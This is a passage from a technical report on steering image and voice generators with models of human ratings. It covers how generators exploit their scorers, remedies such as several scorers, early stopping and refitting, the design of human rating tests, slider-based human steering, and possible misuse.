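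The penalty compares two totals, so it is zero for any picture whose total equals S₀, however much the picture differs in other ways. The distance from ordinary pictures is better evidence because the method didn't optimise it. A simple alternative to *MIRA* is to generate 50 pictures and keep the one with the best score. With equal running time and the aesthetic predictor as the score, GPT-4o preferred *MIRA*'s picture for 24 of 45 prompts (53%), which is no better than chance. *MIRA*'s advantage was clear only for brightness and darkness (82% and 80%), where ordinary draws rarely come close to the goal.

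### Using several scorers

A shortcut that raises one score may lower another. When Liang and colleagues trained a generator on GenEval alone, it drew the right objects but left out the background. Adding HPSv2.1 brought back richer scenes. Exploitation became milder and started later, but with enough training the generator could still come to rely mainly on shortcuts. Training on several scores also slowed progress on each. After the same number of rounds, the GenEval score was 0.92 with training on three scores and 0.98 with training on GenEval alone.

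How much a second scorer helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. If m scorers have errors with standard deviation σ, and each pair of errors correlates at c, their average has an error of

σ · √((1 + (m − 1)c) / m)

Averaging four scorers with independent errors halves the error. If their errors correlate at 0.8, the average still has 92% of the error of one scorer, and adding more scorers cannot bring it below 89%. Correlated errors are likely because HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION predictor all build on CLIP. If CLIP gives a smeared patch and smooth skin similar features, all three can overrate the patch.

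Training two models on the same ratings also causes them to share errors, even if they use different features. If none of the rated faces had a smeared patch, neither model could learn from the ratings that people dislike such patches.

Averaging also lets one scorer's large error outweigh another's correct judgment. Suppose a flaw raises a picture's score by 5 standard deviations on one scorer and lowers it by 2 on another. The average still rises by 1.5, so steering keeps the flaw. Using the lower of the two scores would reject the picture, but it would also reject good pictures that either scorer underrates.

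Pareto methods avoid a fixed average. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. If three pictures score (60, 70), (65, 60) and (58, 65), the picture at (60, 70) dominates the one at (58, 65), and the other two form the Pareto front, the set that nothing dominates. Ba and colleagues use such a front as the training target:

1. Generate and score many pictures for each prompt, and find that prompt's front.
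2. During training, match the scores of dominated pictures to nearby points on the front, and adjust the generator to close the gap.
3. Have a vision-language model check the pictures for early signs of collapse. If it finds them, drop the scorer responsible and return to an earlier checkpoint.

The target for each prompt is then something the generator has already achieved, instead of one value for all prompts. People preferred the results to those of competing methods in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17% of the pictures improved on all four scores. A picture can also reach the Pareto front because of one scorer's error, since the picture with the highest score on any one scorer is always on the front, barring ties, even if its other scores are all poor.

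A team can directly penalise problems it already knows its generator has. ArtifactReward does this for visible artefacts. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) penalises unrequested garbled text, which a checker can recognise in a single picture. To detect a gradual drift towards photorealism, which a single picture can't reveal, it compares each picture with one that the frozen original generator made from the same prompt. Neither check can detect a problem that nobody has noticed yet.

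### Moderate requests and early stopping

Requesting a value well inside the rated range is an easy way to guard against extrapolation. In the example of the rare flaw, suppose a search keeps ordinary draws whose predicted rating is close to the request. For a request 1 standard deviation above the mean, only about one in 1.8 million of the kept draws has the flaw, because a flawed output scores that low only if it is otherwise very poor. The share rises to 1.2% at 3 standard deviations and 64% at 4.

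This doesn't protect against adversarial patterns, which can move a prediction to any value, as may have happened with MPGD-flow in *ScoreDial*'s tyre test.

When the aim is "as high as possible", the corresponding protection is to stop early. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) offers a model for this. While it trains a generator on object or text scores, it tracks PickScore, which the training doesn't optimise, and it judges the final pictures with a combination of three other scorers. A similar procedure for a rated trait would be:

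1. Choose 200 prompts and starting noises, and keep them fixed.
2. At regular checkpoints, generate the 200 outputs and record the mean predicted rating and the mean auditor score.
3. Stop when the auditor's mean has failed to rise for three checkpoints while the predicted rating has kept rising.
4. Return to the checkpoint with the highest auditor mean and look through its outputs.

If the auditor's scores vary between outputs with a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean over 200 outputs has a standard error of about 0.7. If the checkpoints' errors are independent, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints would look about 1.3 points better than it is. An auditor used to choose the stopping point is therefore no longer an unbiased test, and the final judgement has to come from people.

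The stopping point also matters when comparing methods, since a method that stops at a lower score will show less damage. To account for this, Yan and colleagues compared training methods on 12 other measures at the same aesthetic score.

### Robust perception models

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a network less sensitive to small, well-chosen changes. For a perception model R, an item x and its mean human rating y, it minimises the average of

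max (R(x + δ) − y)² over all changes δ no longer than ε

Each training step has three parts:

1. Take a few gradient steps on the pixels in the direction that makes the prediction worse, keeping the total change within the budget ε.
2. Give the altered picture the original rating.
3. Update the model to predict that rating.

Training with three gradient steps per picture takes roughly four times the usual computation. After this training, a small pixel change can no longer move the prediction far, so a steering method has to make larger changes, which people are more likely to see.

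In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether those changes affect how people categorize images. They used standard and adversarially trained versions of one network to compute small changes to photographs, then showed people each altered photograph for 0.2 seconds and asked which of nine animal categories it belonged to. Changes from the standard network had almost no effect. With changes from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

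"Small" here is relative to the difference between two photographs. At the largest budget, the typical change was about 20 levels out of 255 per colour value, which is visible. People also needed changes about twice as large as the network did.

The size of the training budget also matters. A network trained with a budget of 1 transferred less well to people than one trained with a budget of 3, and a budget of 10 made changes of a given size less disruptive. If slightly raised corners of the mouth make a face look more trustworthy, adversarial training with too large a budget could teach a trait-rating model to ignore them.

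Later tests mostly support the finding. *L-WISE* (2024) used a robust network to choose and enhance training pictures for people learning unfamiliar categories. On a later test, these learners beat chance by a margin 33% to 72% larger than a control group's. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people recognised pictures optimised on a robust network more easily than those optimised on a standard one.

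The strongest contrary evidence comes from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used CMA-ES on BigGAN's latent vector to find pictures that two robust classifiers confidently placed in different categories. Sixty people then chose between the two categories. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer among the other participants matched a person's answer about 86% of the time.

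The first result follows partly from the design. The two classifiers always disagree, so a person's answer matches exactly one of them, and agreement averaged over all four classifiers has to be 50%. None of the four did better than the others, which the design did not guarantee. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

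The study also shows the limits of keeping latent vectors typical. Reznik and colleagues capped the noise vector's length at 11.5 (a random vector's is about 11.3), but the search still found hundreds of pictures that the classifiers misjudged. However, the search could also blend two object categories, which BigGAN's training didn't include.

Robust training thus makes gradients more meaningful but leaves errors that search can find. These tests all used object categories, but it is reasonable to guess that robust training would also help with trait ratings. A researcher can try it with little effort by fitting ridge regression to the features of an existing robust network and checking whether cross-validated accuracy drops.

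### Rating steered outputs and refitting

Ratings of steered outputs correct the perception model where steering has found its errors. The loop has four steps:

1. Steer a batch of outputs with the current perception model.
2. Have people rate them.
3. Add the ratings to the old ones and refit the model.
4. Steer a new batch, and repeat until the predictions match the new ratings.

In the example of the rare flaw, 20 randomly drawn faces have a 2% chance of including a flawed one. If each of 20 steered faces is the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates, nearly all will have the flaw. A few hundred ratings of steered faces can then reveal an error that thousands of ratings of ordinary faces would probably miss.

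Refitting without new ratings is a weaker substitute. *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (2020) retrains a predictor on its existing data to correct for the mismatch as the search moves away from that data, but this can't supply information about a region with no data. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) retrains the scorer to tell the generator's current outputs from high-quality reference pictures. The retrained scorer can penalise new artefacts, but it learns to recognise good pictures, not to judge which face looks more trustworthy.

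*Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested the full loop on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The LAION predictor stood in for the raters and supplied 15,360 ratings in four batches, each twice the size of the last. The loop reached an average score of 8.17, compared with 7.22 when all the ratings went to unsteered pictures and the perception model was fitted once. This loop included a KL penalty and a bonus for outputs about which the perception model was uncertain, so that each batch explored new regions. A bare loop without these additions reached only 6.24. The bonus makes sense while collecting ratings, but for the final outputs it is safer to leave it out or subtract it, because uncertain predictions are the most likely to be wrong.

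*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports one round with real people. The team generated about 20,000 ambiguous handwritten digits, and 246 participants gave 116,715 answers. Refitting raised the correlation between one network's uncertainty about a digit and how divided people were from 0.08 to 0.74. Mixing the new digits with ordinary ones in equal numbers kept accuracy on ordinary digits almost unchanged, which is a good reason to keep the old ratings when refitting. Digits are simpler than impressions of faces, but this is direct evidence that ratings of generated images can improve a model where it was nearly useless.

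Refitting fails if the features can't distinguish the flaw from something people like. If a smeared patch and smooth skin produce the same features, new ratings will only lower the prediction for both. Fixing this requires different features or a separate detector for the flaw.

### An example budget of 3,000 ratings

The following schedule shows how someone might steer faces towards a trustworthiness rating of 60 on a 100-point scale. The split is a judgement and does not come from an experiment. At Peterson and colleagues' rate of pay, the ratings would cost about $45 before platform fees.

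| Stage | Faces | Ratings per face | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fit | 120 unsteered | 10 | 1,200 |
| First refit | 35 steered, 10 from the initial set | 10 | 450 |
| Second refit | 35 newly steered, 10 from the initial set | 10 | 450 |
| Final test | 15 new faces, each unsteered and steered | 30 | 900 |

The initial fit gets the largest share of the ratings because steering with a very poor model would waste the later ones. *ScoreDial* fitted usable models to as few as 100 images, although a model of trustworthiness may need more. Two refits are better than one because steering may exploit another error after the first refit corrects one. More rounds would leave too few faces in each.

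The ten repeated faces show whether the steered faces around them have changed how people use the scale. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the repeated faces' mean rating would have to shift by about 6 points to clearly exceed noise. The mean for the 35 steered faces is more precise, with a standard error of about 1 point from differences between ratings. If the model predicts 60 and people give 52, the model still has an error that steering exploits. If people give 59 in the first round, the second refit is probably unnecessary, and its 450 ratings can be used for the final test.

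The final test gets 30 ratings per face because it measures people's impressions rather than training a model. With 15 pairs, the average difference between steered and unsteered faces has a standard error of about 1.3 points from rating noise, or 1.9 if the true effect also varies between faces by 5 points. Either is small enough to detect a 5-point change. The faces must not have appeared in any earlier stage, and the researcher must not train the model on their ratings before reporting the result.

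These totals include only usable ratings. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 of their 400 participants for failing attention checks, so the researcher should recruit more people than the table implies.

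## Testing steered output on people

Only the final test, the last stage of that budget, can show that steering worked, because a predictor that is accurate on its own data may be less accurate on other images. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* scored faces from 27 image generators using several measures, including a network whose predictions of attractiveness correlated at 0.92 with held-out ratings of ordinary photographs. When 550 Americans rated 1,374 generated and photographed faces, the correlation with their ratings was only 0.48. Part of the drop may come from the change of raters, since the training ratings came from observers in China. But the automated scores also got a trend wrong. From version 6 to version 8 of the image generator Midjourney, the generated faces' lead over photographs shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations on the automated scores but grew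 from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a 7-point scale in human ratings.

### The procedure

1. Recruit new raters from the group that will see the output. Until the session ends, tell them neither the requested value nor which items a model has changed.
2. Ask the question that produced the training ratings, on the same scale.
3. Pair each steered output with an unsteered one from the same seed, and show both kinds in random order within one session.
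4. Show some items twice.
5. After the trait ratings, ask what else differs between the two versions.
6. Analyse the results with both the raters and the items as samples from larger groups.

Using the original rating scale matters most when steering aims at a requested value, because a prediction of 60 out of 100 has no fixed equivalent on a 7-point scale. Asking people which of two faces looks more trustworthy is more sensitive to small changes, but it shows only the direction of the change.

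Pairing each steered face with a control from the same seed removes the ordinary differences between faces from the comparison. If the faces' mean ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing 15 steered faces with 15 unrelated ones adds a standard error of about 3.7 points, which pairing avoids. A stricter design than Peterson and colleagues' shows each rater only one version of each face, with half of the faces steered, but it needs twice as many raters to get the same number of ratings per image.

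A second control is worth adding because steering can change an output even when it has no meaningful target. Zhou and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Adherence*, gave three speech generators a neutral instruction and then a nonsense description. In one generator, VoxCPM2, the neutral instruction shifted seven of eight acoustic measurements and the nonsense description shifted five. For a face generator, the equivalent control is to move the latent vector by the usual distance in a random direction. If people rate those faces differently from the unaltered ones, some of the apparent effect of steering comes simply from disturbing the image.

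Having people rate some faces twice separates carelessness from real disagreement. Suppose the difference between a person's first and second ratings of the same face has a standard deviation of 14 points. The noise in one rating is then 14/√2, or about 10 points. If ratings of one face have a standard deviation of 20 points across people, the standard deviation of stable differences between raters is √(20² − 10²), or about 17 points, and those differences would remain even if the raters were more careful.

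Repeats or simple check questions can also identify people to exclude, but the rule has to be fixed in advance.

### Fifteen raters and 40 images

*ScoreDial* tested each trait with 15 raters and 40 images. A test of this size can establish a trend but not the rating of any one image.

If ratings of one image have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of 15 ratings has a standard error of 20/√15, or about 5.2. An image with a mean of 60 could therefore plausibly have a true mean anywhere from 50 to 70. Narrowing that range to 3 points either side of the mean would take about 170 raters. Choosing the image with the highest mean also tends to overstate how good it is. Among 40 images that people in general would rate equally, the one with the highest mean from 15 raters would score about 11 points above average by chance.

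For the trend, suppose the 40 images comprise eight at each of the requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and that images made with the same request truly differ by a standard deviation of 10 points. With the rating noise added, the image means scatter around the fitted line by √(10² + 5.2²), or 11.3 points. The requests have a standard deviation of 28.3, so the slope has a standard error of

11.3 / (28.3 × √40) = 0.063

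People also differ in how strongly they respond to the trait. If individual slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2, this contributes 0.2/√15 = 0.052, bringing the total standard error to about 0.08. A measured slope of 0.6 then has a 95% interval from about 0.44 to 0.76. This is precise enough to show that ratings rise with the request, but by less than one point per point requested, even though hardly any of the 40 individual images has a well-measured rating.

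The same reasoning applies to an average difference between steered and unsteered faces. If J raters each see both versions of F faces, the squared standard error of the difference is

v²/F + w²/J + 2s²/(F · J)

where v is how much the effect of steering varies between faces, w is how much it varies between raters, and s is the noise in one rating. With 15 faces, 30 raters, v = 5, w = 6 and s = 20, the last term alone gives a standard error of 1.3 points, and all three give 2.2. An analysis that treats the 900 ratings as independent would call a 4-point effect clear, when it is borderline. Ten times as many raters would reduce the standard error to 1.4, but so would four times as many faces.

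Mixed-effects models estimate these terms from the data. The hiring experiment in the beauty-bias study used one with a separate baseline for each participant and each test face. For the yes-or-no decision to interview a candidate, the planned model didn't converge, so the researchers reported an average over the population instead. A model for steered faces should also let the effect vary between raters and between faces, because v and w describe this variation. If such a model fails to fit, a simple check is to compute the result twice, first with one average per rater and then with one average per face. If the effect is clear only with the rater averages, it may depend on a few unusual faces.

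### Changes that nobody requested

In August 2026, Zhou and Wu mainly audited how precisely people can control a generated voice. They had each generator read a text neutrally and then in a voice described as deep, bright or rough, keeping the reference speaker and seed the same. They steered with text descriptions instead of a perception model, but their listening test suits either method. Ten listeners judged 45 pairs of readings. Three listeners heard each pair, and the majority decided.

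Listeners heard the requested change in 51.1% of pairs and an unrequested one in 51.1%. Both occurred in 22.2%. In numbers of pairs:

| | Unrequested change heard | No unrequested change heard |
|---|---|---|
| Requested change heard | 10 | 13 |
| Requested change not heard | 13 | 9 |

Listeners therefore noticed the requested change and no others in only 13 of 45 pairs (29%). Unrequested changes were no more common in pairs where listeners heard the requested change, so they don't seem to be a by-product of successful steering.

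These figures are rough. The 95% interval for the requested change runs from 38% to 64%. The test had no pairs of two neutral readings, so nobody knows how often these listeners would report a change when none was requested. On pitch, loudness and speaking rate, two listeners gave the same answer on the five-point scale only 22% of the time, compared with 20% for random answers. They came within one point of each other 64% to 71% of the time, compared with 52% for random answers.

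A second test compared two ways of choosing among three candidate voices. The first chose the voice with the highest target score, an acoustic measure such as lower pitch for "deep". The second, VoDER-Cal, chose the voice that had changed least in other respects from those with at least 75% of the highest target score. Its choices averaged 99.1% of the highest score. Listeners found VoDER-Cal's choice closer to the neutral reading in rate, loudness, pitch or voice quality in 63% of judgements, and the other voice closer in 10%.

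Almost equal target scores did not guarantee that listeners would hear the target equally strongly. They found it more strongly expressed in the top-scoring voice in 30% of judgements (40) and in VoDER-Cal's voice in 21% (28), and heard no difference in the rest. Chance could easily produce this gap, so the experiment doesn't prove that VoDER-Cal weakened the target. Asking listeners about the target's strength is still useful because the acoustic score alone can't settle this.

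### Success, bias and failure

An average can hide very different outcomes for individual outputs. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, sorted theirs by what people chose. They used the gradient of an emotion classifier to make faces that lay between two emotions, such as anger and fear. Participants saw each face for 0.2 seconds and picked one of six emotions. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who chose the two intended emotions, the categories are:

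| Outcome | Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Success | p₁ + p₂ > 0.6, and the smaller share is above 0.25 | People divide between the two intended emotions |
| Bias | p₁ + p₂ > 0.6, and the smaller share is below 0.25 | Most people see one intended emotion and few see the other |
| Failure | p₁ + p₂ < 0.6 | Too many people see something else |

Nearly 80% of the 1,678 images were classed as either success or bias. That isn't a success rate, because a plainly angry face would count as bias even though the aim was an ambiguous face. The sorting is also noisy, because 22,450 trials gave each image only about 13 answers. If 30% of people would see fear in a face, there is a 42% chance that no more than 3 of 13 choose it, which puts the face below the threshold for success.

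The scheme can also be used for rated traits if its categories are redefined. A steered face could count as a success if its mean rating is within 5 points of the request, as bias if the rating moved in the right direction but missed the request by more than 5 points, and as a failure if the rating didn't move or moved the wrong way. Sorting individual faces this way takes about 60 raters per face, because 15 are too few to estimate a mean rating to within 5 points. To measure off-target change, it would be useful to also count how many of the successes changed in some other way that people noticed.

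### Letting people steer with sliders

If people must judge the result anyway, they can also do the steering. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, turned a group of participants into a search procedure. For faces, they reduced StyleGAN's latent vector to its ten main directions of variation, each limited to two standard deviations either side of the average. The procedure then ran as follows:

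1. Start a chain from a random face and choose a word, such as "serious".
2. Give a participant a slider that changes one of the ten directions, and ask for the position that best fits the word.
3. Collect settings from five people and take the average.
4. Pass the resulting face on with a slider for the next direction. After the tenth, return to the first.

The name comes from Gibbs sampling, a method that draws from a complicated distribution by updating one number at a time while the others stay fixed. Let U(z) be how well the face from latent vector z fits the word. Harrison and colleagues assume that a person's sense of this fit contains random noise, and that the person picks the position where fit plus noise is highest. With a standard choice of noise distribution, the probability of a position is proportional to exp(γU), where γ is larger when the noise is smaller. Over many steps,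 the chain visits each latent vector with a frequency proportional to

exp(γ · U(z))

This is the steered distribution from the start of the report, except that people's judgement replaces the perception model, γ replaces 1/α, and every face within the sliders' range has equal starting probability. Averaging five settings effectively raises γ, so the chain spends more time near the best faces and explores less.

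The main face experiment used 18 chains of 50 steps, three for each of six words, with 293 participants. A separate group of 179 then rated the faces, about 52 times each. Most of the improvement came in the first ten steps, a single pass through the sliders. In tests with colour words, sliders gave better results than the older method of choosing between two options, probably because a slider setting conveys more information than a binary choice.

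Trustworthiness was the one trait the chains captured poorly. Harrison and colleagues attribute this to the judgement being subjective, which fits the finding that very little of the variance in trustworthiness ratings is shared between raters. Taking the most popular slider position instead of the average didn't help. The chains also inherited biases from StyleGAN's training photographs, which probably contributed to the prevalence of white faces.

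van Rijn, Mertes and colleagues (2022), in *VoiceMe*, applied the method to finding a voice that suits a face. Participants adjusted ten directions in the space of a speech generator's voices while watching the face speak, and the program averaged three settings at each step. In 48 hours, 180 people completed 99 of 120 chains of 22 steps. A separate group of 110 people rated the match between voice and photographed face at 2.7 out of 5 for the random starting voices and 4.0 for the later ones. Paintings and cartoons improved less. Over the first ten steps the voices also moved closer to the real speaker's voice, which participants had never heard.

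### Gradients and evolution from human answers

HumanGAN uses people to train a generator's weights. Ueda, Fujii and colleagues (2021), in *HumanACGAN*, describe the method and extend it to requests for a particular class of sound. The program takes a generated sound x, makes a small random change Δ, and plays a listener both x + Δ and x − Δ. The listener's answer becomes a number D between −1 and 1, positive if x + Δ is better. After R such comparisons, the estimated gradient at x is

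(1 / 2σ²R) · Σ Dᵣ · Δᵣ

where σ is the standard deviation of the changes. Each change counts in proportion to how much the listener preferred it. Ordinary backpropagation then carries this estimate from the sound to the generator's weights, so the only derivative that people have to supply is the one a perception model would otherwise provide.

Ueda and colleagues tested it on two Japanese vowels, using 50 sounds, five comparisons per sound and four rounds of training. The sounds moved into regions that listeners had separately rated as more natural and closer to the requested vowel. But the generator produced only two numbers per sound, and the researchers list scaling to more dimensions as an unsolved problem. Scaling is difficult because five comparisons estimate the gradient less accurately as the number of dimensions, d, grows. In an approximate calculation that assumes noiseless answers,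 the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about √(5/(6 + d)), which is 0.79 for two dimensions, 0.56 for ten and 0.10 for the 512 of StyleGAN2's latent vector.

An evolutionary search needs only one rating per candidate. In *Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience*, Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2024) showed 20 people ten generations of eight animal pictures and used each person's fear ratings to breed the next generation. The search did not settle on any kind of animal in the generator's full 768 dimensions, but it worked in about six generations after the researchers reduced these to 80. In the last three generations, the pictures scored an average of 1.67 points higher on a 10-point fear scale than pictures bred on random scores. The same people guided the search and gave the final ratings, so the result does not show that the pictures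 would frighten anyone else.

Another condition replaced the ratings with skin conductance, a physical sign of arousal, measured in real people. Those pictures also mostly turned into insects, but people reported no more fear than with random scores (a difference of 0.05 points).

### The cost of human steering

The table's estimates of the cost of human answers use 5 cents per slider setting (20 seconds at the $9 an hour that Harrison's and van Rijn's teams paid) and 1.5 cents per rating or comparison (Peterson and colleagues' rate). They exclude the costs of computing and the final test.

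| Method | Human answers | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs Sampling with People, one pass | 50 slider settings | $2.50 per face |
| Gibbs Sampling with People, 50 steps | 250 slider settings | $12.50 per face |
| VoiceMe | 66 slider settings | $3.30 per voice |
| Evolution on fear ratings | 80 ratings | $1.20 per set of eight pictures |
| HumanACGAN, two vowels | 2,000, if one listener judges each pair | $30 once |
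| Perception model with the One Million Impressions design | About 32,000 ratings | $480 once |
| Perception model with the 3,000-rating schedule | 2,100 ratings before the final test | $32 once |

Sliders cost $2.50 per face, which is less than the $480 perception model for up to about 190 faces and less than the $32 one for up to 12. A psychologist who needs a few faces for one experiment can reasonably skip the perception model, but a company that needs thousands would spend less with one.

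When people score the output directly, there is no perception model to exploit. They can't prefer an adversarial pattern they can't see, and if they move a slider far enough to make the output grotesque, they can move it back. But these methods work in only a few dimensions, so they can't change features outside the chosen directions. VoiceMe's ten dimensions covered only 25% of the variation between voices. None of these experiments aimed at a requested value, such as 60 out of 100. Participants who adjust a slider can also respond to one another's earlier choices, so new raters still have to judge the result.

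### Whether a changed rating changes behaviour

Designers usually want to change what people do, and a higher rating is only a step towards that. In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) tested whether calmer pictures would make people spend less time on a social media feed. Their perception model, trained on 20,460 rated images, predicted valence and arousal. They used it to steer pictures towards neutral valence and low arousal in three ways: adjusting properties such as contrast and colour, changing a latent style vector, and guiding a diffusion model, which could also change the content.

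The first two methods moved the predictions further than the diffusion method. But when 56 people rated 12 pictures in every version, neither of these methods lowered arousal, and both made the pictures look worse. Changing the style vector also moved valence slightly away from neutral. The diffusion method brought valence to the neutral midpoint and lowered arousal, with no significant loss of quality. Converting the pictures to greyscale also lowered arousal but reduced quality.

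The researchers then tested the diffusion method in a preregistered experiment with a simulated feed. Participants had five minutes in total and could switch to a second feed after 30 seconds. The analysis covered 182 people, who saw original, greyscale or steered pictures in the first feed. Time in that feed did not differ significantly between the groups (P = 0.874). Neither the greyscale group nor the steered group reported significantly different valence or arousal from the group that saw original pictures, although the researchers had kept only pictures that the method visibly changed.

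The "disengagement timing" in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of the 171 people who left the first feed before time ran out. Among them, both edited groups left earlier than the group with original pictures (P = 0.037 for steered pictures and 0.044 for greyscale). But this analysis excludes everyone who stayed the full 300 seconds, including six people with steered pictures and one with originals. If these two groups had both averaged 120 seconds, excluding those people would leave averages of 101 and 117 seconds, a 16-second gap created by the exclusion alone. The preregistered result is the one to rely on, though a test with about 60 people per group could easily have missed an effect smaller than half a standard deviation.

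In the first of the two studies, each person rated every version of each picture, which makes small differences visible. In the second, each person saw one version and rated the whole feed once afterwards. An effect that is clear in the first kind of test may be too small to notice in ordinary use.

The hiring experiment in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, from October 2026, comes closer to a decision with consequences. Its 570 participants rated applicants for a customer service job and chose whom to interview, with the written qualifications held constant. Despite the large gap in attractiveness between the generated and real faces, applicants with generated faces scored only 0.16 points higher on hireability and 0.13 points higher on trustworthiness, both on 7-point scales. They were chosen for an interview 84.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% for applicants with real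 faces, a difference that could be due to chance.

The clearer effect, described earlier, was on the real applicants whom everyone rated afterwards. Participants who had seen the generated faces chose to interview 72.5% of these applicants, compared with 77.4% in the group that had seen only real faces. Retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching was mild and nobody rated how much more attractive it made the faces. The generated faces also differed from the real ones in polish and demographic mix, so attractiveness may not be the only cause. No job was at stake, and the researchers had picked very attractive faces.

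### Misuse

The same emotion regressor could raise arousal instead of lowering it, and Gebhardt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use it to keep people online longer. Their results give little reason to think this would work well, but they tested only lowering arousal, and only for five minutes. A fraudster might likewise steer a profile picture to look more trustworthy. In the hiring experiment, a very large difference in attractiveness helped the applicant little. A picture may matter more where there are no written qualifications, as in an advertisement or a message from a stranger, and even a small advantage can be worthwhile to someone who sends a million messages.

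The harm to bystanders is the more worrying result. If the difference in interview rates held in actual hiring, about 49 fewer of every 1,000 real applicants would get an interview after recruiters had seen highly rated generated faces. This could happen without anyone intending it, and restricting perception models would do little to prevent it, because the researchers picked faces that people had already rated highly. Rules about where generated faces may appear next to real people would address the problem more directly.

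Steering can also introduce discriminatory changes that nobody requested. Gebhardt and colleagues' diffusion method sometimes changed people's apparent skin tone, and often made them look older or less conventionally attractive. The researchers think this happened because the emotion ratings, which came largely from Western databases, were correlated with these features, so following the gradient changed them too. They call for an audit before any public release, measuring these shifts on a balanced set of pictures. In a test on people, this means that the off-target questions cover apparent age, gender and skin tone, and that the answers are reported separately for each group of people shown.
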